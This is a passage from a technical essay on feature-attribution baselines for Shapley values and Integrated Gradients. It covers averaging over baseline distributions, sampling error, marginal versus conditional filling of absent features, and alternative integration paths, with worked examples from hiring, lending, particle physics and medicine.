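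The average of the attributions can also mislead. Scores of 2.5 and 2.5 suggest that the two features contribute equally, but in each comparison one of them contributes 90% of the difference.

For a linear model, averaging the attributions over many baselines gives the same scores as using the average baseline. Feature $i$ scores $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ against each baseline, which averages to $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$. The two procedures can differ for a nonlinear model, even one that is a sum of separate terms for each feature. With $f = x^2$ at $x = 2$ and the baselines −1 and 1, averaging the attributions gives 3, while using the average baseline of 0 gives 4.

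The two methods have been confused in software. DeepSHAP originally ran the DeepLIFT method once, with the average input as the baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) revised it to average the attributions from individual baselines and called this the correct approach, with linear models as the exception. Averaging attributions is correct if the aim is to compare the input with the members of a group. Using the average input as the baseline is a legitimate alternative if that average is a meaningful state, as climatology is to a forecaster.

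Chen and colleagues also tested whether averaging over baselines lets black pixels receive credit. They explained a network's classifications of three small photographs of black objects, a plane, a horse and an ostrich. With a black baseline, dark pixels got little credit even though the photographs contained many of them. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, dark pixels got a large share of the credit. This is expected from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, because few of the training images are black in the same places.

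### One comparison at a time

Shapley values can also use a baseline distribution. The common approach is to fill in the absent features with values from many baselines, average the model's outputs, and compute the Shapley values from these averages. Merrick and Taly proved that this gives the same result as computing baseline Shapley values for one baseline at a time and averaging them:

$$\phi_i(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[\phi_i(x, r)\big].$$

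This holds because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of outputs, so averaging over baselines before or after taking the sum gives the same result. In game-theoretic terms, each baseline $r$ defines a "single-reference game", and the familiar Shapley scores are averages of the scores from these games. The result doesn't cover the version that draws absent features conditional on the features kept, because the distribution then changes with the set of features kept.

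In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model returns 1 (hire) for applicants who are both male and good lifters, and 0 for everyone else. The prediction to explain is for an applicant who is both.

| Baseline | Score of "male" | Score of "good lifter" | Share of applicants | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 25% |
| Good lifter, not male | 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
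| Male, not a good lifter | 0 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Weighting the rows by their share of applicants gives scores of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter". Equal weights give 0.375 for each. The four single comparisons are the same in both cases, so the weights account for the whole difference.

Merrick and Taly find the unequal scores unintuitive, because the model treats the two features identically and the applicant has both. But 90% of the applicants are male, so this person differs from the others mainly in lifting, and scores of 0.45 for lifting and 0.05 for "male" are reasonable in a comparison with these applicants. Checking whether the rule itself is discriminatory requires a different comparison, such as with a woman who is a good lifter. Against her, "male" gets the full score of 1, but she has zero weight in the first average. Lundstrom and colleagues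 show the same dependence for expected gradients, where two features that the model treats alike, and that have equal values in the explained input, are guaranteed equal scores only if the baseline distribution also treats them alike.

### The weights are part of the question

*FRInGe* describes expected gradients as reducing the dependence on any specific baseline. They do, but the scores then depend on the distribution the baselines are drawn from, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* questions whether averaging has only postponed the problem. It suggests using the training data, which avoids inventing a distribution but also means that the scores compare an input with the whole dataset.

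Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of baselines matters with a network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. They explained its output for a 74-year-old man against 1,000 random people and then against 1,000 men over 60. Compared with the random sample, his age and sex were the main factors. Compared with the older men, his age mattered less, and his sex had no effect because every baseline was also male. Physical activity mattered much more, since older people are less active than the population as a whole. An epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare this man with the general population, so the second set of scores is more useful, but only because the comparison better fits the epidemiologist's question.

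Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, compute the weights from the model's outputs instead. They object that equal weights treat all baselines as equally informative. For each baseline, they mask the explained image's pixels in order of their IG scores until the output drops to a set fraction of its original value. If this takes $D$ pixels, the baseline's weight is proportional to $1/D$. The final scores add up to the output for the image minus the weighted average of the baselines' outputs.

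Across seven image networks, these weights did 19 to 36% better than equal weights on a deletion test, which measures how quickly the output falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. Some improvement was expected, because the weights are based on nearly the same quantity. A separate overlap-based measure improved by 6 to 19%. The six baselines were black, white, two other plain colours taken from the image and two noise images, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with baselines drawn from the data.

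A more basic problem is that the weights change from one image to the next, so two heatmaps can be based on different comparisons without the reader knowing. If a lender weighted accepted applicants in this way, each rejected person would be compared with a different group, chosen because it produced a sharp explanation. This may be acceptable for finding the pixels that a network responds to, but not for explaining a decision to the people it affects.

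### Heavy quarks against ten known processes

The experiment by Bardhan and colleagues is useful here because physics determines the group but not the weights. The signal is a pair of hypothetical B quarks, each with a mass of 1.5 TeV, almost nine times that of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. One B quark decays into a bottom quark and a new particle of 0.4 TeV, which then decays into two bottom quarks. The other decays into a top quark and a W boson.

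The classifier, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, was trained on half of the roughly one million simulated collisions. Another 20% were used to select the best version, and the remaining 30% to test it. The 200 background baselines included about 20 collisions from each of the ten processes. Bardhan and colleagues compared each of the 5,000 heavy-quark collisions they wanted to explain with every baseline, then averaged the million comparisons into one score per feature.

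They averaged the background comparisons in two ways. With equal weights, the average shows what distinguishes heavy quarks from the ten known processes when each counts the same. With weights proportional to the processes' cross-sections, which measure how often they occur, the average shows what distinguishes heavy quarks from the collisions that the Large Hadron Collider would produce.

The two questions are very different. *Machine learning-enhanced search for a vectorlike singlet B quark* (Bardhan, Mandal and colleagues, 2022) lists cross-sections for the backgrounds in a closely related search. The most common process, a W boson with jets, has a cross-section of 195,000 picobarns, about 320,000 times that of the rarest, a pair of top quarks with a Higgs boson, at 0.61 picobarns. Physicists narrow this gap by selecting collisions. For example, requiring a jet from a bottom quark and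 another very heavy jet removes most of the W bosons, but a few processes still dominate.

The jet masses ranked much lower with cross-section weights than with equal weights. Both background rankings used the same 200 baselines, so the difference must come from the weights.

Both background rankings beat the zero baseline in the retraining test, but the cross-section weights did only slightly better than equal weights. Bardhan and colleagues think this result needs more study. Their ablation test on the original network showed no clear pattern, mostly because so many features carry overlapping information.

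One reason for caution is the number of baselines behind the weighted average. With weights $w_j$, an average has roughly the precision of an equally weighted average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

baselines. If two processes have nearly all the weight in equal parts, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 40 instead of 200, and if one process dominates, it is about 20. Averaging over 5,000 heavy-quark collisions doesn't help with this, because all of them share the same baselines. Drawing more collisions from the common processes would.

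The experiment also covers only one simulated search, with one pair of particle masses and one network design. Testing whether averaging itself improved the ranking would require comparing the 200 baselines with a single baseline, either a typical background collision or the average of all 200.

### How many baselines are enough

If the baselines are a random sample from the group, the average score has a sampling error, and the single-baseline scores show how large it is. For $N$ baselines, Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval as

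$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average score of feature $i$ and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of its scores across baselines. This requires no further runs of the model. It can also cover the error from trying only some of the orders in which features switch, as long as one draws a new random order with each baseline.

In a bicycle rental model, 100 random baselines gave the hour of the day an average score of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. Using the full test set narrowed the interval tenfold, to between 0.0 and 5.1, which takes about a hundred times as many baselines. The official implementation of KernelSHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, shows a warning when users supply more than 100 baselines.

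A rule of thumb for the number of baselines can therefore be badly wrong. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) cites the usual figures for random sampling, about 100 points for an error of 10% and 10,000 for an error of 1%. These figures assume that the standard deviation of the scores is about equal to their average. The hour's average is only about 3, but the interval for 100 baselines implies a standard deviation of about 130. A standard error of 10% of the average, or 0.3, would take $(130/0.3)^2$, or nearly 190,000 baselines. When an average is small because large scores cancel, reporting the large scores makes more sense than estimating the average precisely.

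Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the sampling error for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 sets of baselines at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 and recomputed the scores with each set. Going from 100 baselines to 1,000 cut the variance of the scores by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the variable, compared with the factor of 10 expected in theory.

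The ranking of the variables was less stable than this suggests. Yuan and colleagues compared rankings with a measure from machine translation that equals 1 when all neighbouring variables stay in the same order. It rose from 0.43 with 100 baselines to 0.64 with 1,000. A more lenient measure, based on whether variables stay in the same quarter of the ranking, was already 0.87 with 100. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle. The study covers one dataset and one network, but it gives a good reason to report which variables are near the top instead of their exact ranks.

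Choosing the sample more carefully can reduce the number of baselines needed. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, which picks a small subset whose averages closely match those of the full data for a wide range of smooth functions. In tests on more than 50 datasets, it often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many baselines. Picking the centres of clusters often gave larger errors. Yuan and colleagues mention clustering and sampling from dense regions as ways to get a representative set, but both can leave out unusual cases and so change the distribution the average is meant to represent.

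None of this applies to the choice of group. A narrow confidence interval around a comparison with all applicants doesn't measure the comparison with accepted applicants. The interval also describes only the average, not the individual comparisons. The hour's average score was within about 2.5 rentals of the true value, but its scores against single baselines differed by hundreds, so the standard deviation $s_i$ should be reported with the average. In *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez make a related proposal for images and map the variance of the gradients alongside their mean.

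### Grouping the baselines

When single comparisons disagree, an analyst can report several averages instead of one. Merrick and Taly group similar comparisons with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In their most informative example, their model gave a well-educated person a probability of about 0.06 of earning more than 50,000 dollars.

| Baselines | Average output | Relationship | Capital gains | Education | Marital status | Age |
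|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Group 1 (10.2%) | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Group 2 (55.3%) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Group 3 (4.4%) | 0.99 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Group 4 (28.0%) | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Group 5 (2.1%) | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

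Education raises the output by 0.08 against group 4 and lowers it by 0.47 against group 5, presumably people with even more education, although it seems irrelevant in the first row. More than half of the baselines are in group 2, whose outputs are as low as this person's. They leave almost no difference to explain and pull every average towards zero. Capital gains explain most of the difference from group 3, but that group is too small to affect the overall average much.

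These groups are useful for finding patterns that an average hides. They are harder to turn into an explanation, because the algorithm forms them from the scores and someone must then work out what the members of each group have in common. The analyst also has to choose the number of groups. Members of a group have similar scores because the algorithm grouped them by score, so their agreement is not evidence of anything.

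Chen and colleagues group the baselines before computing any scores. They divide people into eight clusters by age and sex alone and compare each person with the nearest cluster. They recommend grouping by meaningful features that people can't change, so that the scores concentrate on the features they can change. Such a group is easy to describe, for example as men between 62 and 75, and nobody can tailor it to the result. But its members may still differ a lot in weight or blood pressure, and scores against them can cancel as they do for the whole population. An analyst can combine the two approaches by choosing the group based on the question, then clustering the scores within it to check whether their average is a fair summary.

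## Dealing with the unreal inputs between baseline and explained input

Even when the baseline and the explained input are both real cases, an attribution method runs the model on other inputs that may be impossible. With $n$ features, the Shapley procedure uses up to $2^n$ inputs for each baseline, and all but two of them mix features from the two cases. IG uses inputs along the straight line between the two cases, where every feature is partway between its two values.

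Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model trained on three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Rectangles fit this description if the features are length, width and area. Suppose we explain the output for a 2 × 3 rectangle, $(2, 3, 6)$, with a 1 × 1 square as the baseline, $(1, 1, 1)$. The Shapley procedure creates six mixtures, such as $(2, 3, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 6)$, and none of them is a possible rectangle. The midpoint of IG's line, $(1.5, 2, 3.5)$, is also impossible, because a 1.5 × 2 rectangle has an area of 3.

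These impossible inputs can change the scores a great deal. Each of the following models returns the correct area for every real rectangle, and IG and the baseline Shapley value agree on the scores:

| Model | Output for 2 × 3 | Output for 1 × 1 | Score of length | Score of width | Score of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| $11x_3 - 10x_1x_2$ | 6 | 1 | −20 | −30 | 55 |

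The first two rows are useful if we want to know how each model computes its answer. The third is harder to defend, because its model equals $x_3 + 10(x_3 - x_1x_2)$. The term in brackets is zero for every rectangle, so the large scores come entirely from inputs that can't occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that whenever the features obey a constraint, adding a multiple of that constraint to a model doesn't change its output on real data. Training on real data therefore doesn't favor one version over another.

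Higgs and colleagues warn that in physical systems, too, IG's path can cross states without physical meaning even if it starts and ends at physical ones. In the Lorenz-63 system, the midpoint between a state $(x, y, z)$ in one lobe and its mirror image $(-x, -y, z)$ in the other is $(0, 0, z)$, which a chaotic trajectory can never reach.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

When a Shapley method fills in absent features from the data instead of a single baseline, there are two common ways to choose the values. Let $S$ be the set of features kept at their actual values and $\bar S$ the set of absent features. Each method replaces the output for $S$ with an average:

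$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Marginal filling takes the absent features' values from a random case, regardless of the kept features' values. Conditional filling takes them only from cases that match the explained input on the kept features. Some papers call the resulting scores interventional and observational Shapley values, respectively.

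If we keep the length and width of a 2 × 3 rectangle and fill in its area, marginal filling inserts the area of a random rectangle, while conditional filling always inserts 6. Only the marginal scores are averages of scores computed against single baselines.

Merrick and Taly compare the two with a second model for the moving company. This one hires every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift:

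| Applicant | Share of applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither male nor a good lifter | 10% | 0 |
| Good lifter, not male | 0% | 0 |
| Male, not a good lifter | 40% | 1 |
| Male and a good lifter | 50% | 1 |

The prediction to explain is 1, for a man who is a good lifter. The average output is 0.9, so the scores have to add up to 0.1. The two ways of filling give these averages:

| Features kept | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
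|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional filling differ only in the third row. Marginal filling gives the good lifter the sex of a random applicant, who has a 10% chance of being a woman. Conditional filling draws the sex only from good lifters, who are all men.

With marginal filling, "male" adds 0.1 whether it comes first or second, and lifting adds nothing, so "male" scores 0.10 and lifting scores 0. With conditional filling, whichever feature comes first adds 0.1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.05. Merrick and Taly object that these equal scores hide the model's bias by suggesting that it relies on lifting as much as on sex.

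Marginal filling gets its answer by running the model on a woman who is a good lifter. No such person is in the data, but she could exist, and the model's output for her shows that it rejects women however well they lift. So an out-of-distribution input can be the one an auditor needs. An impossible rectangle is less useful, because nobody will ever run the model on one.

### The case for marginal filling

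In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal filling with a causal argument. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The real features may affect one another, but the numbers affect only the model's output. So we can find the effect of one input by setting it to a value and leaving the others unchanged.

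In the hiring example, changing the entry for lifting doesn't change the entry for sex. If the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, the expected output after setting the inputs in $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is marginal filling. The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the inputs instead of merely observing them. Conditional filling treats the kept values as observations, so learning that an applicant is a good lifter also tells us that he is male. This formula requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the outside world.

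Marginal filling takes the values of all the absent features from the same case, so it breaks their links with the kept features but not with one another. The Quantitative Input Influence method draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the links among the absent features.

Marginal filling and a single baseline always give a score of zero to a feature the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this property essential, and they use a linear model of disease progression in people with diabetes to show that conditional filling violates it. The data contained ten features for each of 442 patients, and the fitted model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional filling gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness review, such scores could make a model appear to use a feature that its developers had deliberately excluded.

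Their other objection is about estimation. The simplest way to fill in conditionally is to find training cases that match the explained input exactly on the kept features, but continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If each of the explained patient's values is unique in the data, keeping any single feature leaves only that patient. The average output is then $f(x)$, so the first feature in each order gets the entire difference and the rest get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives the ten features identical scores, whatever the model does.

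A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to produce this result. One remedy is to accept approximate matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different scores when they allowed differences of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and they found no clear way to decide how large a difference to allow.

Conditional scores also change if someone adds a redundant feature. Kumar and colleagues consider adding an exact copy of $B$, called $C$, to a model with features $A$ and $B$. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model return $AB$. We explain the output of 1 when all the features are 1.

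| Features in the explanation | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Score of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The average output is 0.25, so each row adds up to 0.75. Adding the copy raises $A$'s score and lowers $B$'s, although the model hasn't changed. The copies' combined score of 0.333 also differs from $B$'s original score. If $B$ is a protected characteristic and $C$ a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits could reach different results just because one included $C$.

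Kumar and colleagues discuss repairing this with causal knowledge. If $C$ is known to be an effect of $B$, the analyst can average only over orders in which $B$ comes before $C$. $C$ then gets zero, and the other features get the scores that the same rule would give them without $C$. But the scores now depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a serious limitation. If $B$ and $C$ are exact copies, the analyst can instead switch them together as one feature, which gives the pair 0.375.

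With marginal filling, $C$ gets zero as long as the model doesn't use it. But a model that returns $AC$ gives the same outputs on all real cases, and marginal filling then gives $B$'s whole score to $C$. Marginal scores therefore depend on which of two interchangeable features the model uses, while conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

### The case for staying on the data

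The main argument against marginal filling is that it relies on outputs that training did not control. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, marginal filling combines some pixels of one digit with pixels from other digits, producing an image that looks like none of them. Because such inputs affect the scores but don't occur in normal use, a developer could design a model whose behaviour on them makes its explanations misleading.

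Conditional filling gives the same scores to any two models that have the same outputs on the data, so all three models of the rectangle get the same explanation.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead treat absent features as unknown. They argue that the natural substitute for the model's output is its expected output given the known features. For someone known to be 1.90 metres tall, this means averaging the model's output over the weights of tall people, not of everyone.

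To avoid exact matching, Aas and colleagues propose several ways to estimate the conditional distribution:

- Assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which there is an exact formula.
- Keep each feature's own distribution and use a normal distribution only for the dependence between features.
- Use real training cases, giving more weight to those close to the explained input on the kept features.
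- Combine these, using real cases when few features are kept and a normal distribution when there are more.

The combination is useful because close matches become scarce as the number of kept features grows. To handle larger problems, Frye and colleagues train either a generative model to fill in the absent features or a second model to predict the average output directly. Each approach adds another model that can be wrong.

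Aas and colleagues tested their methods in a simulation with three equally correlated features and a linear model. They measured accuracy against the exact conditional scores. KernelSHAP, which uses marginal filling, was less accurate than every conditional method once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Because of the benchmark used, this result shows how quickly the two kinds of score diverge but can't show which is right. For a linear model, marginal filling gives the ordinary contribution relative to the mean, which many people would call the correct answer.

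Two features are enough to see how correlation affects the scores. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and the model returns $x_1$. Knowing $x_2$ changes the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to $\rho x_2$. The conditional scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12 \rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 \rho x_2,$$

while the marginal scores are $x_1$ and 0. At $(1, 1)$ with a correlation of 0.9, conditional filling gives 0.55 and 0.45. When $\rho = 0$ the two methods agree. This holds for any model if the features are independent, because the kept features then carry no information about the absent ones.

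SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for explaining models, has added to the confusion. As Janzing and colleagues point out, SHAP's theory uses conditional filling, but KernelSHAP approximates it with marginal filling, which is easier to compute. Aas and colleagues wanted to improve the approximation, whereas Janzing and colleagues thought marginal filling was better than the conditional filling it was meant to approximate. Anyone who uses KernelSHAP gets marginal scores, even if the accompanying text defines SHAP with a conditional average.

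### How much unreal inputs distort the scores

Frye and colleagues measured the effect of unreal inputs in a simulation where they knew what made each outlier unusual. Each case had 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In the 99% of cases that were normal, all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden value. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a method that uses decision trees to detect outliers, identified every case correctly.

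An explanation counted as correct if the first five features got the five largest scores. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional filling made far fewer errors. Frye and colleagues traced the errors of marginal filling to its mixtures, which combine features from cases with different hidden values and so create new outliers.

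The choice of baselines may also have contributed. Suppose an outlier's first five readings are about 1 and its other 15 are about 0. It differs from a normal case where every reading is about 0 mainly in the first five, so they get nearly all the credit, but it differs from a normal case where every reading is about 1 mainly in the other 15. Marginal filling averages over both kinds of baseline. Using only normal cases that match the 15 readings should therefore have given better results, even with unreal mixtures, but Frye and colleagues did not test this.

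Their criterion also somewhat favours conditional filling, because it describes how the data were made and not how the forest works. A forest might detect an outlier from only three of the five features, and a faithful explanation of that forest would give the other two low scores. The error rates come from a case with extremely strong dependence between features, so they shouldn't be taken as typical.

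Frye and colleagues found a different distortion when they averaged scores over many cases to estimate each feature's contribution to a model's accuracy. Their network classified abalone, a kind of sea snail, as younger or older than the median age. Marginal filling gave one feature a large negative contribution, as if the feature made the model less accurate. The data included four weights and three lengths that were closely correlated, so marginal filling produced many animals with impossible proportions. Conditional filling gave very different scores.

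### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal filling is better for explaining a particular model, while conditional filling is better for learning about the process that produced the data.

Their example for the first purpose is a loan application. They trained a logistic regression model on Lending Club data to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. Then they set the features to their averages one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the marginal score of a feature is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average. The example still illustrates why marginal scores suit someone who wants to know what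 the lender's model responds to.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. A biologist looking for genes to test would want to know about the omitted genes too, since the model may have selected the wrong one from the group.

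Marginal scores gave about the same benefit as conditional filling when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. So for this kind of discovery, one can change the model instead of the attribution method.

The result of Frye and colleagues for an ideal model shows what conditional scores describe. If a classifier returns the true probability of a class $y$ given all the features, averaging it over the absent features leaves the true probability given only the kept ones:

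$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the model. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, where a random forest predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of features. The first forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data, agreed with the gains in accuracy from retraining with each feature added. Such scores show which drugs are good predictors of LSD use, but not which ones this forest relies on.

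Conditional filling can even give credit to a feature that isn't among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data from 25,535 people, without using body mass index (BMI) as an input. When they included BMI in the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference, and the other scores shrank.

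This could help reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic it is not supposed to use. But it doesn't mean that changing someone's recorded BMI would change the output, and Chen and colleagues note that looking at the correlations themselves can also reveal stand-ins.

When a baseline has been chosen to fit a question, marginal filling or a single baseline is usually the better match because it keeps the comparison fixed, even though it produces unreal mixtures. A question like "why this applicant rather than those who were accepted?" calls for comparison with one group, but conditional filling changes the group every time another feature is kept. Restricting conditional filling to accepted applicants is also hard, because it would need accepted applicants with the same income, debts and credit history as the rejected one, and there may not be any.

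### Building only possible mixtures

Sometimes the analyst can avoid this trade-off by changing what counts as a feature. Chen and colleagues suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that changing one factor doesn't produce an unrealistic input. For the rectangles, we can switch only length and width and compute the area from them:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, x_2, x_1 x_2).$$

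Every mixture is now a real rectangle. The three models in the table above all become $x_1x_2$, so with the same 1 × 1 baseline, length scores 2 and width scores 3 for each model. But area no longer has its own score, so we can't tell from the explanation whether a model uses the area directly or multiplies the sides.

This works whenever the modeller knows how some inputs follow from others, as is often the case with engineered features such as a debt-to-income ratio. Switching debt and income and then recalculating the ratio avoids applicants whose ratio contradicts their other entries. Some mixtures can still be unlikely, since they may pair one applicant's debt with another's much lower income.

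When features are correlated but there is no formula for calculating one from another, analysts can switch closely related features as a group, such as all the weights and lengths of an abalone. This creates fewer unrealistic mixtures of baseline and explained values, but the group gets only one score. Aas and colleagues similarly propose adding up the scores of dependent features when presenting results. This makes the explanation easier to read but doesn't avoid the unreal inputs, because the method has already evaluated them.

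### Other paths for Integrated Gradients

IG doesn't have to follow a straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the explained input, one can define

$$A_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, by the same argument as for the straight line. Changing the path between two fixed endpoints affects only how the total is divided.

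Even a realistic path doesn't remove all dependence on unreal inputs. Suppose the rectangle's sides grow steadily from 1 × 1 to 2 × 3 while its area always equals length times width. Every point on the path is then a real rectangle, but area still gets all 5 under the model $x_3$, while length gets 2 and width gets 3 under $x_1x_2$. The scores differ because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, and a real rectangle's length can't change while its width and area stay the same. To get the same scores for both models, we have to calculate the area from the sides before taking the gradient, as above.

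Several methods use a generative model to keep the path close to the data. Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which Jha and colleagues applied to exons, compresses the baseline and the explained input into short lists of numbers, moves in a straight line between those lists and decodes each point along the way. Manifold Integrated Gradients is similar but follows curved shortest paths through the compressed space. Both methods require a trained generative model, and its errors can affect the path.

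Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, avoid the need for a generative model by changing the order in which parts of an image appear. On the straight line, broad shapes and fine texture grow at the same rate. Kim and colleagues suspect that the early texture causes erratic gradients, which show up as speckles in the final heatmap. Their method treats the difference between image and baseline as a table of numbers and splits it by singular value decomposition:

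$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term is a simple pattern of rows and columns, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. Strong patterns usually describe large shapes, and weak ones describe details and noise. The path adds strong patterns first. With the default settings, the strongest pattern grows during the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong grows between 30% and 70%, and the weakest grow during the last 40%.

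Kim and colleagues tested the scores by adding pixels to an image, or removing them, in order of importance and recording the classifier's confidence. They subtracted the result for removal from the result for addition, so higher is better. On ImageNet with a network called ResNet18, the results were:

| Path | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line (ordinary IG) | 0.159 |
| Enhanced Integrated Gradients | 0.150 |
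| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.160 |
| From a blurred image to a sharp one | 0.312 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 |

The spectral path took about 16% more time than ordinary IG. It also did best in a test on smaller images, in which Kim and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network. This result makes it less likely that the path's advantage comes only from how the network responds to damaged images.

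The two methods designed to stay near the data did no better than the straight line. Realism may still help, because all the paths except the blurred one started from a black image, and a path from such a baseline has to begin outside the data. The quality of the generative models may also matter. But the spectral path's success can't be credited to realism, since its intermediate images are coarse approximations of a photograph and the method never compares them with real images. Kim and colleagues say that their mathematical reason for this ordering doesn't guarantee faithful scores.

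The method is also less general than ordinary IG because it relies on strong patterns being the meaningful ones, which is often true of photographs. In a small test on text, it came close to ordinary IG only with settings that made its path nearly straight.

*FRInGe* changes the endpoint as well as the path. It starts at the explained image and alters it step by step until the classifier's class probabilities are as close to equal as possible. It also defines the intermediate stages by their predictions. The square roots of the class probabilities form a point on a sphere, and the method follows the shortest arc from there to the point where all classes are equally likely. For a two-class prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway stage is about 0.72 and 0.28.

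At each stage, the method searches for a change to the image that moves the prediction towards the next stage. Limits on the change in prediction and in pixel values keep the steps small, and a smoothing penalty discourages speckled changes. The method then multiplies the gradients along the route by the changes in the pixels, adds up the products, and reverses the sign so that the scores describe the change from the final image to the explained one.

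*FRInGe* reports its clearest gains on a test that restores pixels to a blurred image, starting with the most important. The test gives a higher result when the running total of the attribution scores closely matches the classifier's confidence. With ResNet-18, *FRInGe* scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary IG. A path from a blurred image to a sharp one scored 0.577 and did better than *FRInGe* on simpler tests that consider only the order of the pixels. The paper suggests that this path may have benefited because the tests also used blurring.

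To get these results, the user gives up the choice of baseline. Each input image gets its own final image, and the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two, whether or not the classifier is truly undecided about the final image. A doctor can't use this method to compare a scan with last month's. The paper mentions that one could aim for a different prediction, such as another specific class, but the user still wouldn't choose the image that produces it.

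The route isn't guaranteed to be realistic either, because the method follows the classifier's predictions and has no model of what real photographs look like. Its smoothing penalty prevents some of the least natural changes. The scores did worse on most of the tests without the penalty, which means that much of the improvement depends on an assumption about images. Other kinds of data would need a different assumption.

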